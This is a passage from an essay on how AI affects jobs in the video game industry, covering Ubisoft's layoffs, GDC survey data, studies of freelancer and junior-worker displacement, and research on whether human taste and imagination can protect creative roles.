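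Kotaku attributes Ubisoft's trouble to a shortage of big hits over five years and to expensive failures such as *Star Wars Outlaws* and *XDefiant*. The *Star Wars* licence, one of the most famous in entertainment, did not protect the people who made *Outlaws*.

Ubisoft also has a savings target that predates the current AI tools. It wants to reduce its fixed costs from €1.75 billion in 2022–23 to €1.25 billion by March 2028, and had reached about €1.435 billion by March 2026. AI can make this target easier to reach even if AI wasn't the reason for it. A company in this position is unlikely to spend the hours that AI saves on more characters or levels.

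### A successful remake and 166 layoffs

*Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced*, a remake of a 2013 pirate game, came out on 9 July 2026 and sold 2 million copies on its first day (Ubisoft's *Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced launches with 2 million copies sold* (2026)). It lifted quarterly bookings to €388.9 million, above the forecast of about €370 million, according to Gamereactor's *Black Flag Resynced beat Ubisoft's expectations, and 166 people were laid off* (2026). Ubisoft credited expensive editions, in-game purchases and better-targeted marketing, none of which requires many more developers.

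Ubisoft's second-quarter bookings beat the forecast but fell 21% from €490.8 million a year earlier. Half-year bookings fell from €772.4 million (Ubisoft) to €644.7 million (Ubisoft). CriticalPixel's *Ubisoft's €254.5M Loss and a Creative House Merger* (2026) reports a loss of €254.5 million for those six months.

Remakes are a useful test of whether AI was already changing Ubisoft's costs, because coding agents work best when they have a finished game to copy. Ubisoft owns the rights to *Assassin's Creed*, so if AI had already made remakes much cheaper, the company would have had a strong reason to make more of them after July. Instead, according to Aurum, it put all its other remakes on hold in October. This suggests that AI had not yet greatly reduced the cost of remakes, though Ubisoft may have had other reasons for the pause, such as wanting to concentrate on new games.

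### What Motherbrain might change

Motherbrain develops AI that players meet during a game. Ubisoft's plans include characters that remember earlier conversations and "AI game masters" that manage what happens across a large world. The November cuts fell mainly on production and support roles, which overlap little with Motherbrain's work. Ubisoft hasn't said how many people Motherbrain employs, what its budget is or when a commercial game will use its technology.

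An AI game master could later reduce the work of mission designers, who now place events and encounters by hand. Ubisoft also intends Motherbrain to work with outside partners and creators, so some of the displacement could happen at studios that Ubisoft doesn't own.

Ubisoft's other uses of AI are more relevant to the people it has been cutting. In May it mentioned smarter bots that help its testers and tools for managing increasingly complex game production, but it gave no figures for hours saved. These tools might have indirectly affected its decision in November about how many people from cancelled games it could use elsewhere, since a testing team that already has good bots has less need for extra testers.

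Ubisoft's workforce fell by 25% in four years, but this doesn't show whether AI reduced the labour it needed, because Ubisoft doesn't publish a measure of its work. If its work also fell by 25%, AI saved it no labour. If its work fell by 15%, each unit took 12% less labour, and AI could be one of the reasons. Ubisoft's investment in development fell by 12% in the year to March 2026, while headcount fell by only about 7%, so it may also have ordered less from outside contractors, whose job losses don't appear in its headcount.

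AI probably played a small part in the cuts so far, but it could matter much more when Ubisoft recovers. The company expects significantly more new releases in the two financial years from April 2027, and it still plans to cut its fixed costs by another 13% from their March 2026 level. Some of those releases are delayed games that its staff have already partly made. For the rest, Ubisoft is planning to do more with fewer people. If it succeeds with the help of AI, many of the 5,200 lost jobs won't come back.

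### What 2,600 game workers reported

The Game Developers Conference (GDC), the industry's best-known professional event, surveys people in the industry for its *State of the Game Industry* (2026). The November 2026 edition had more than 2,600 respondents from 69 countries, according to *GDC survey captures changing game professional views of AI adoption* (Takahashi, 2026). Of these respondents, 34% had lost a job in layoffs during the previous two years, and 54% of those people were still out of work. About 18% of all respondents had therefore lost a job and not found another.

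*40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report* (Lane, 2026) calls the 40% a slight rise and adds that more than half of respondents thought the technology was harming the industry. GDC had published the previous edition of the report in January.

| | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,300 | more than 2,600 |
| Lost a job in layoffs within two years | 28% | 34% |
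| Use generative AI at work | 36% | 40% |
| Think it harms the industry | 52% | more than half |

These changes could partly reflect who answered. In January, 30% of people at game studios used generative AI, compared with 58% at publishers and in fields such as marketing. The overall figure was 36%, so about a fifth of respondents came from the second group. If that group had grown to 36% of respondents by November, overall use would have reached 40% even if nobody had changed their habits. GDC also tried to reach more people outside North America and Europe. Japanese developers use AI far more than the overall average, so adding some of them would have raised it too.

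Using AI at work can also mean using it only for minor tasks. In the January survey, 81% of those who used AI at work did so for research and brainstorming, and 47% for everyday tasks such as emails. Only 19% of them, or about 7% of all respondents, generated game assets with it.

By contrast, a survey by Omdia, the research firm that works with GDC on its report, found that AI use fell from 36% to 29%. It would be surprising if a fifth of users had given up on the tools while coding agents were improving so quickly, though some may have. A difference in who answered could easily produce a seven-point change in either direction. Together, the two surveys are poor evidence of a trend, but they do suggest that a large share of people in the industry did not consider themselves AI users, which makes it harder to blame AI for most of the layoffs.

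GDC's layoff figure has a similar weakness, because people choose whether to take part. Those who have just lost a job may be keener to answer questions about layoffs. If they were twice as likely as others to respond, a result of 34% would mean that only about 20% of the workforce had lost a job. But people who have left the games industry may never see the survey. If those who had lost a job were half as likely to respond, the true figure would be about 51%. The survey shows that layoffs are common, but it can't measure the rate to within a few percentage points.

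### Layoffs by role and by type of company

In January, 64% of artists, 63% of designers and writers and 59% of programmers thought generative AI was harming the industry. These figures are weak evidence of whose work AI is taking, because the question was about the industry as a whole and the gap between artists and programmers is only five points. An artist who has lost no work to AI may still object to the use of other people's pictures for training, and a programmer may worry about a flood of bad games.

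Actual layoffs are a better guide. In GDC's 2025 survey, taken in late 2024, 11% of all respondents reported losing a job in the previous twelve months.

| Field | Lost a job within a year |
|---|---|
| Narrative | 19% |
| Visual arts | 16% |
| Production and team leadership | 16% |
| Programming | 12% |
| Game design | 9% |
| Business and finance | 6% |

Writers lost their jobs most often in this survey, as their high exposure would suggest. But few writers answer such surveys. If 120 responded, for example, the typical random error would be 3.6 percentage points, and the difference between writers and artists could easily be due to chance. Producers lost their jobs as often as artists did, although in 2024 AI could do much less of a producer's work than of a concept artist's.

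Cancelled projects would explain that better than AI would. When a game is cancelled, its producer has nothing left to manage, but the company still needs a finance department. Employers' most common explanations in that survey were restructuring, falling revenue and market changes.

About two-thirds of respondents at AAA studios said in January 2026 that their company had laid people off within the past year, compared with a third at independent studios. Large studios employ more people, so they are more likely to have laid someone off even if each worker faces the same risk. They also depend more on a few very expensive games. AI tools are available to both kinds of company, and some of the heaviest users are very small teams, so this difference does not look like an effect of AI either.

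### Freelancers felt AI first

A studio can cut freelancers by no longer commissioning work from them, without a restructuring plan. The clearest early evidence of displacement therefore comes from online marketplaces for freelance work, which cover many industries besides games.

In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) examined nearly 1.4 million job posts on a large freelancing site from July 2021 to July 2023. They compared posts for work that new AI tools could do with posts for work that was harder to automate. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for the first kind of work fell by 21% relative to the second. Posts for writing fell by 30% and for software development by 21%. After image generators arrived, posts for graphic design fell by 18% and for 3D modelling by 16%.

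The last figure is surprising because tools that built 3D models barely existed in 2023. Some clients may have replaced 3D renders with AI-generated 2D images. That works for a dragon on a leaflet, but game studios usually need a model they can animate, so the loss of game work was probably smaller.

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) looked at freelancers on the site Upwork. After ChatGPT appeared, those in writing-related fields got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5% less than comparable freelancers in less affected fields. For people who made or edited images, jobs fell by 4% and earnings by 9% after the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney.

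In both groups, earnings fell by more than the number of jobs, so the remaining jobs paid less on average. This matches the experience of the Chinese illustrator whose clients offered a tenth of her old fee for correcting AI pictures. A count of jobs wouldn't show that drop in pay, because a poster she painted and a poster she corrected would each count as one job.

Both studies stop in 2023 and cover tools that are now several generations old. Demand has probably changed more since then, and the change could also affect game programmers who take short contracts. American employment figures up to 2024 show less damage, and employment of writers and authors rose slightly. Employees are harder to replace than freelancers, partly because job posts leave out much of what employees do.

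### Beginners who never get hired

Young employees are in a similar position to freelancers, since a company can stop hiring them without dismissing anybody. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people mainly used AI to do tasks for them, and were absent where they used it more to help with their own work.

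Technology companies may have been cutting jobs anyway because they had hired too many people. The researchers allowed for this by comparing workers within the same company, where a bad year should affect exposed and unexposed jobs alike. This comparison doesn't rule out every other explanation. For example, a company short of money might cut junior programmers first, even without AI, because their work pays off later.

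*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini, 2025) supports the AI explanation with data on 285,000 American companies. In early 2023, companies that adopted generative AI began to employ fewer junior workers than those that didn't, while senior employment kept growing. The decline came mainly from slower hiring rather than dismissals.

Beginners can lose work to AI even if they use it as well as anybody. He and colleagues found that junior and senior engineers had similar gains in output. But a senior programmer who used to give small tasks to a beginner can now give them to an AI agent. Game studios have many such tasks, including adjusting the difficulty of a level, writing 30 versions of a guard's greeting, modelling crates and replaying a section after every change.

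A studio can lose many jobs without layoffs if it hires fewer beginners. A studio that hires ten beginners a year and keeps each for an average of ten years will eventually employ 100 people who started there. If it cuts hiring to five a year, that number will eventually fall to 50.

Studios that hire fewer beginners now may regret it later, since all experienced artists and designers start as beginners. But a single studio has little reason to pay for training when a competitor could hire the person afterwards. Contract studios that compete on price can least afford that expense.

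### Expansion, interest rates and budgets

The wave of layoffs began before AI could do much of the work. A tracker kept by the developer Farhan Noor counted about 10,500 games industry layoffs in 2023 and 14,600 in 2024. During the pandemic, people spent more time and money on games, and companies hired as if this would last. The Swedish group Embracer bought dozens of studios and then lost a planned $2 billion partnership in May 2023. A few weeks later, it began closing studios and cancelling games. There is no public evidence that an AI tool was involved in that decision.

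Borrowing also became more expensive. The US central bank kept its interest rate near zero until March 2022, then raised it above 5% in little more than a year. Higher rates are especially hard on game publishers, which may wait five years for any income from a game. Suppose a game costs $100 million now and will bring in $150 million in five years. If investors want a return of 3% a year, that future income is worth 150/1.03⁵ = $129 million today, and the game looks profitable. If they want 9%, it is worth 150/1.09⁵ = $97 million, and they would rather not fund the game, even though neither it nor its developers have changed.

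Bigger budgets make each failure more damaging. A publisher that makes ten games for $20 million each can survive several failures, but if it spends the same $200 million on one game, a single failure can lead to hundreds of layoffs. Ubisoft has explained its own trouble in a similar way.

These causes explain the timing of the layoffs better than AI does. They also make AI more attractive to the people who pay for games. If AI could shorten development from five years to three, the income in the example would be worth $150 million/1.09³ = $116 million at the higher rate, and the game would again be worth making. AI could therefore save some projects that high financing costs would otherwise make unprofitable. Their developers would have work, though for three years instead of five.

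### More games with less paid work in each

If AI halves the number of people needed to make a game, the industry must make twice as many games to keep the same number of jobs. Many people hope that cheaper development will lead to enough new games to employ everyone. If the industry goes from making ten games with 100 people each to making 15 with 50 people each, total employment falls from 1,000 to 750.

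The mix of jobs would also change. If each game has one director, the number of directors rises from 10 to 15, while the number of other workers falls from 990 to 735. An experienced designer who wants to direct a game might benefit, but most of the 255 people who lose their current jobs would have to find work elsewhere.

Demand may not grow even that much. Demirer and colleagues found that AI had increased software releases by 30%, but people did not use new apps any more than before. If players have no more free time, 15 games must share roughly the income that ten did. Ubisoft has responded to a crowded market by making fewer games, and so far AI has not led it to reverse that decision.

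Shorter projects also mean that workers spend more of their time between jobs. Someone who works on a game for three years and then needs three months to find the next job is without pay for 8% of the time. If AI shortens the project to one year and the search still takes three months, that share rises to 20%. Three months is probably optimistic, since more than half of the GDC respondents who had lost a job in the previous two years were still looking or had given up.

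## Whether taste and imagination protect a job

Many people in the industry expect AI to take over the routine work of making a game and leave them the creative part. Strauss Zelnick, who runs Take-Two Interactive, has defended this view repeatedly. In November 2026, shortly before *Grand Theft Auto VI* came out, he told investors that "hit creation remains the purview of human beings", as Gamereactor's *Take-Two CEO* (2026) reports. He said technology had made it much easier to create an object on a computer, but no easier to make a hit.

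### The case for protection

Zelnick bases this on how models learn. In remarks that Aftermath collected, he said that "a data set is backward-looking, while creativity is forward-looking". A model trained on existing games can learn what players liked about them, but has no data on how players will respond to something that doesn't exist yet. GRYOnline.pl's *Kevin sam w domu miał być klapą, a stał się hitem* gives the example of the film *Home Alone*, which looked like a flop before it became a hit.

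Cheap production could also make good judgement more valuable. Suppose a studio has ten prototypes, one of which would earn $50 million as a finished game while the others would earn nothing. Picking at random brings in $5 million on average. A director who finds the right one half the time brings in $25 million on average, so that director's taste is worth $20 million. Few studios can afford ten prototypes at $2 million each, but nearly all could if AI brought the price down to $20,000.

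Zelnick expects ordinary artists to benefit too. His example, in TweakTown, is a button Take-Two's artists already have that fills an area with grass. He thinks AI will do the same for much more of their work, leaving them time to create an incredible creature. According to 3DM's *《GTA6》母公司CEO：人工智能不会取代任何人* (2026), he said in August 2026 that the vast majority of the company's 13,000 employees do creative work every day. He didn't expect AI to cut development costs by much, but thought it could make games noticeably better.

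Zelnick has a financial reason to say this, since Take-Two's shares would be worth less if investors thought anyone with a coding agent could make a hit. Human designers learn from old games too, and training on past work doesn't limit a model to repeating it. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. But a computer can't check whether a game is appealing the way it can check a proof, because finding out requires asking players.

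*Home Alone* is also a weaker example than it looks. If experienced people expected the film to fail, their taste didn't identify the hit either. When hits surprise everyone, making many attempts may matter more than choosing well, and AI makes each attempt easier.

### A blind test against trained writers

The best evidence on how human creative work compares with AI's comes from prose. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared 28 writers with three AI models. Nearly all the writers were current or former students of leading American master's (MFA) programmes in writing. Writers and models were both asked to imitate one of 50 acclaimed authors in a passage of up to 450 words. They received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed account of what should happen.

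The same 28 writers, along with 516 general readers with college degrees, then compared a human passage with an AI passage, without knowing which was which, and chose the better-written one. The writers never judged their own work. In a separate test, the judges also saw the author's original and chose the passage closer to its style.

In the first round, the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) had only the instructions. For the second, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained it further on a small, specific set of texts. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. Then they trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn the descriptions back into that author's prose. They left out the passages that the writers had to imitate.

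| Judges and question | AI chosen, instructions only | AI chosen, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

The paper reports odds ratios, which make the votes sound more lopsided than they were. An odds ratio here is the odds of choosing the AI text divided by the odds of choosing the human one, so a 70 to 30 split gives (70/30)², or about 5.4. The first column of the table converts these ratios into shares, and the second gives the paper's own estimates.

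Before fine-tuning, the trained writers clearly preferred human prose, while general readers already leaned towards AI prose. After fine-tuning, which removed many of the clichés that had annoyed the trained writers, both groups preferred AI prose. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the AI passages before fine-tuning and 3% after.

Training a model on one author's work and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276, with a median of $81. The writers would have charged about $25,000 for a manuscript of that length. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that the model's cost leaves out the work of turning raw text into a novel. But if an editor spent 300 hours on that work at $40 an hour, the total would still be less than half a writer's fee.

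This is strong evidence that good prose style does not protect a writer, even though the models are now old. The evidence about imagination is much weaker, because the instructions specified what happens in each passage, so the original author had already done most of the inventing. A 450-word passage also has no plot to keep coherent. The second round used only 30 AI passages, and the human writers may not have written their best because they were working in somebody else's voice.

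But a writer on a licensed game works under much the same conditions. The character already has a voice, the designer has decided what happens in the scene, and most lines are short. The game's buyers are also more like the general readers than like the trained writers.

The trained writers also found it hard to trust their own taste after learning what they had chosen. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports interviews with 21 of them, many of whom said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing. Some began to define the purpose of writing by the process and intention behind it instead of the quality of the result, but a publisher that pays for the result may not share that view.

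### Scripts, pictures and playable scenes

The result was closer in a much larger but less controlled test, a New York Times quiz that asked readers to compare AI and human passages. More than 86,000 people took it in March 2026, and 54% of them preferred the AI text, according to Chakrabarty and colleagues. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) points out that Claude, the AI in the contest, had also picked the human passages it competed against, and that some of them were not especially good. FlowingData adds that short, isolated passages don't require sustained coherence, and expects longer ones to favour human writers for now.

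Some tests of longer work favour people. In *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026), five readers compared 15 scripts from an AI system with human scripts for the same episodes. They chose the human script 47 times and the AI script 21 times, with seven ties. The only screenwriter among them preferred the AI version in nine of the 15 pairs, while the other four readers chose it in 12 of their 60 judgements. With so few readers, it is hard to know whether the screenwriter's taste was better than the others' or just different.

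In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 keen readers to compare human and AI translations of 15 recent novels. The readers preferred the human translations, but they guessed correctly which was which in only 17 of 30 cases and tended to prefer whichever version they believed to be human.

The belief that a human made something matters for pictures as well. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test from late 2024 in which 11,123 people tried to tell 26 AI-made pictures from 24 human ones. The typical participant got 60% right, and the two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-made. People thought their own favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, while 54.6% of other participants thought so about the same pictures. Even among those most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite.

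People who make AI art submitted the AI pictures in that test, so the pictures benefited from human taste, though they presumably didn't take the days a painter would have needed. An art director with an image generator has the same advantage. Players may object when they find out a picture is AI-made, as they did with *Call of Duty*, but they can't dislike it for that reason if they think a human made it.

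The most direct evidence for games comes from Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AAAWorld*. They asked AI models to build small 3D scenes for a web browser, each using the main rules of a commercial game but new characters, art and code. Screened volunteers watched a video of the commercial game, played the AI version (usually for a minute or two), and rated how much of the original's quality it had reached. The best averages were about 48%, on a scale where anything below 50% meant clearly worse than similar games.

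The comparison was not blind, because the volunteers knew they were not playing the original, and a few minutes in a browser can't represent a full game well. Still, the results suggest that the best AI models are much further from matching good commercial games than from matching good short prose. How well a scene played affected its rating more than how it looked, and good pictures rarely made up for weak play, which at present favours designers over artists.

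### How a model learns what people like

A model can learn some of an audience's taste from records of what people chose. AI companies call this preference training, and a common version has three steps:

1. The model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. The company collects a large number of such choices.
2. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*, so that the difference between two scores predicts which answer people will pick. The predicted share who prefer A to B is 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r*A − *r*B)).
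3. The company trains the first model to produce answers with higher scores. A penalty with the weight *β* keeps it from moving too far from what it produced before.

The trained model can be more one-sided than the people it learned from. Suppose 60% of people prefer stories with a happy ending, 40% prefer a sad one, and the model wrote both equally often before this training. The difference in scores is then ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. After ideal training, happy endings are *e*^(0.405/*β*) times as common as sad ones. If *β* is 0.1, they are 58 times as common, so 98% of the stories end happily.

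*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that when groups disagree, a model produces the majority's favourite far more often than the size of the majority justifies. People's choices may also favour the conventional. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that, even when two answers are equally correct, people tend to pick the one that is more probable under a base model, which has not yet had preference training.

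*StoryScope* (2026) found that AI stories explain their themes more than human stories do and usually follow a single plot with few loose ends. Human stories jump around in time and leave more for the reader to work out. A game writer with an unusual style therefore has some protection from a standard chatbot.

But this average taste comes from combining many people's, and a company doesn't have to do that. Chakrabarty and colleagues removed much of it by training on one author at a time. A studio could record which sketches its art director accepts and rejects, and train a model on those decisions to learn the director's taste, much as King's level tool learns from its designers' feedback.

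So far, models have been worse at judging creative work than at producing it. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on 1,800 pairs of creative texts that were matched in length and free of factual and grammatical errors. The most common kind of reward model agreed with human preferences only 52.7% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that many reward models prefer AI stories to human-written ones that people like better, though a model trained on more human-written stories made this mistake less often. Models also have difficulty judging novelty. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) found that small changes to the instructions greatly changed how accurately AI judges rated the novelty of scientific ideas.

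Zhou and colleagues trained a model to review games from recordings of people playing them. Its average error fell from 30 points to 7.5 on a 100-point scale, mostly because it learned how harshly people grade. Its taste barely improved, though. When it had to say which of two versions people had clearly liked better, its accuracy went from 77.2% to 77.4%. A smaller model, which had to play the games itself, improved from 61% to 70%.

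The same study compared different kinds of feedback. GPT-6 Astra revised its scenes three times, and the volunteers rated them again.

| Feedback given to the model | Change in players' rating (points out of 100) | Change in automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions, the same for all games | −0.3 | +2.3 |
| Reports from automatic tests | −3.4 | +4.0 |
| Short critiques from experienced developers | +3.2 | +2.5 |
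| Ratings and comments from players | +5.1 | +2.9 |

Automatic feedback improved the scenes' test results but made the scenes worse according to people, so human judgement was still necessary. But comments from volunteers who had played for about a minute helped at least as much as critiques from experienced developers. Some of these volunteers also gave the final ratings, but with them excluded, player feedback still beat automatic feedback by 3.7 to 5 points. A studio can get this kind of judgement from its customers, often for free, so the need for human taste doesn't always create a job for a designer.

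### Many attempts instead of one good idea

A studio that can't get a brilliant idea from a model on request can ask for many ideas, but somebody still has to find the best one. If one attempt in 100 is good, 300 independent attempts will include at least one good result about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95).

A mediocre automatic judge can help with the search. Of the 300 attempts, three are good on average. If the judge keeps 80% of the good attempts and 20% of the bad ones, a person has to look at about 62 instead of 300. At ten seconds each, reviewing 62 sketches takes about ten minutes.

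Games take much longer to judge. Playing 62 games for ten hours each would take 620 hours, or about four months of full-time work. The method is therefore a much greater threat to concept artists, whose work a director can judge at a glance, than to people who design long games. It also works well for Candy Crush levels, because King can score each one automatically.

The calculation assumes that the attempts differ from one another. If a model produces 300 versions of nearly the same idea, the studio has in effect made only a few attempts, and the one good idea may not be among them.

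### Why AI-assisted work looks alike

In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), writers who received story ideas from AI produced stories that readers rated as more creative but that were more similar to each other. The experiment first made this loss of variety widely known. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could restore the variety and where they would have to step in.

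One study split the writing of a short story into a plan, a draft and two rounds of review and revision, with a different person or a separate AI agent handling each stage. Independent readers rated the stories' creativity on a scale of one to seven, giving the all-AI stories 5.10 and the all-human ones 4.35. But AI stories written from the same prompt were more alike, scoring 0.19 on a measure of how much they differed, compared with 0.53 for the human stories. For example, in two of the AI stories, a researcher treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

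The researchers then put one person at a time into an otherwise automatic process. When a person made the plan, variety increased without lowering the creativity ratings, and the increase lasted through all the later AI stages. When a person did the revisions, variety also increased, but the ratings fell. People who wrote the draft or the reviews made much less difference. The participants were ordinary online workers and the model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now very old, so professionals with current tools might get different results.

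This supports Zelnick's claim that human imagination adds something, but it doesn't show that the claim holds for as many people as he suggests. If people make the most difference in planning, a studio might keep one planner and automate the other stages.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied what happens as more people use the same AI. If a share *x* of them use it, the average difference between two randomly chosen works is

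*D*(*x*) = (1 − *x*)²*D*ₕ + *x*²*D*ₐ + 2*x*(1 − *x*)*D*ₕₐ

Here *D*ₕ is the average difference between two works made without AI, *D*ₐ between two made with it, and *D*ₕₐ between one made with it and one made without. With invented values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.45, variety falls from 0.5 to 0.4 when half of the people use AI, and to 0.2 when everyone does. Two-thirds of the loss comes after half of them have adopted it, so people in an industry could think for a while that there is no problem.

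No single studio has much reason to prevent the loss of variety, because it benefits from better work and bears only a small part of that loss. But when most games look alike, one that doesn't should be easier to notice. This makes an imaginative designer more valuable if players want something different and the publisher is willing to take the risk.

People's advantage in variety may not last. Nguyen and colleagues found that using five models and a range of invented personas usually kept more variety than using one model. Sometimes a partly AI-assisted group was more varied than a group without AI. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) describes a technique that made AI text 85 to 167% more varied, and the 16 people who tried it rated the results as more coherent and useful. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes training that rewards an answer only if it is both good and different from the others.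 These methods can produce more options, but somebody still has to recognise the good ones.

### Three directors in a team of 100

Even if AI cannot match the best human judgement, whether most jobs survive can still depend on how many people studios pay for their judgement.

Suppose a team of 100 people has three directors, one each for the game as a whole, its art and its story, and AI never takes over any of the directors' work. The other 97 people spend part of their time making decisions that AI can't make and the rest carrying them out. AI lets them carry out those decisions four times faster and, to keep the example simple, its work needs no checking. The table shows how many people the same game would then need.

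| Share of the 97 people's time spent on judgement | People needed for the same game | Break-even growth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 42 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 64 | 1.6 |
| 80% | 85 | 1.2 |

For the 20% row, the calculation is 3 + 97 × (0.2 + 0.8/4) = 41.8. Unless the studio orders more work, it keeps all three directors and cuts 58 of the other 97 jobs. Even if it doubled the number of directors because they had so much more to choose from, it would add only three jobs.

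Zelnick says that nearly everyone at Take-Two is creative every day, so he would presumably place the company in one of the lower rows. He has a point, since designing a door involves dozens of small decisions that no director makes, and a modeller has to work out how a mask fastens at the back. But people who do something creative every day may still spend most of their time on other work, and the company has not published figures on how its employees divide their time.

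Small decisions are also less protected from AI than large ones. Players will accept any of several reasonable door sizes, so a model's usual answer is often good enough. AI only has to match the work the publisher pays for now, and the publisher of a replacement-level game has never paid for the best. The staff of *Skull Island*, for example, may have had plenty of taste, but they had only one year to make the game.

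The artists who no longer have to make lawns will keep their jobs if Take-Two orders enough creatures, which it may well do for a series as profitable as *Grand Theft Auto*. In that case, demand for more and better content protects their jobs, and their taste helps only if the company wants to pay for more of their work.

Cheaper production could raise directors' pay, as in the example of the ten prototypes, but it doesn't guarantee as many jobs for them. If AI prepares the options and filters out the obvious failures, an art director may have time to supervise two games instead of one. Unless publishers then make twice as many games, the industry will need fewer art directors too.
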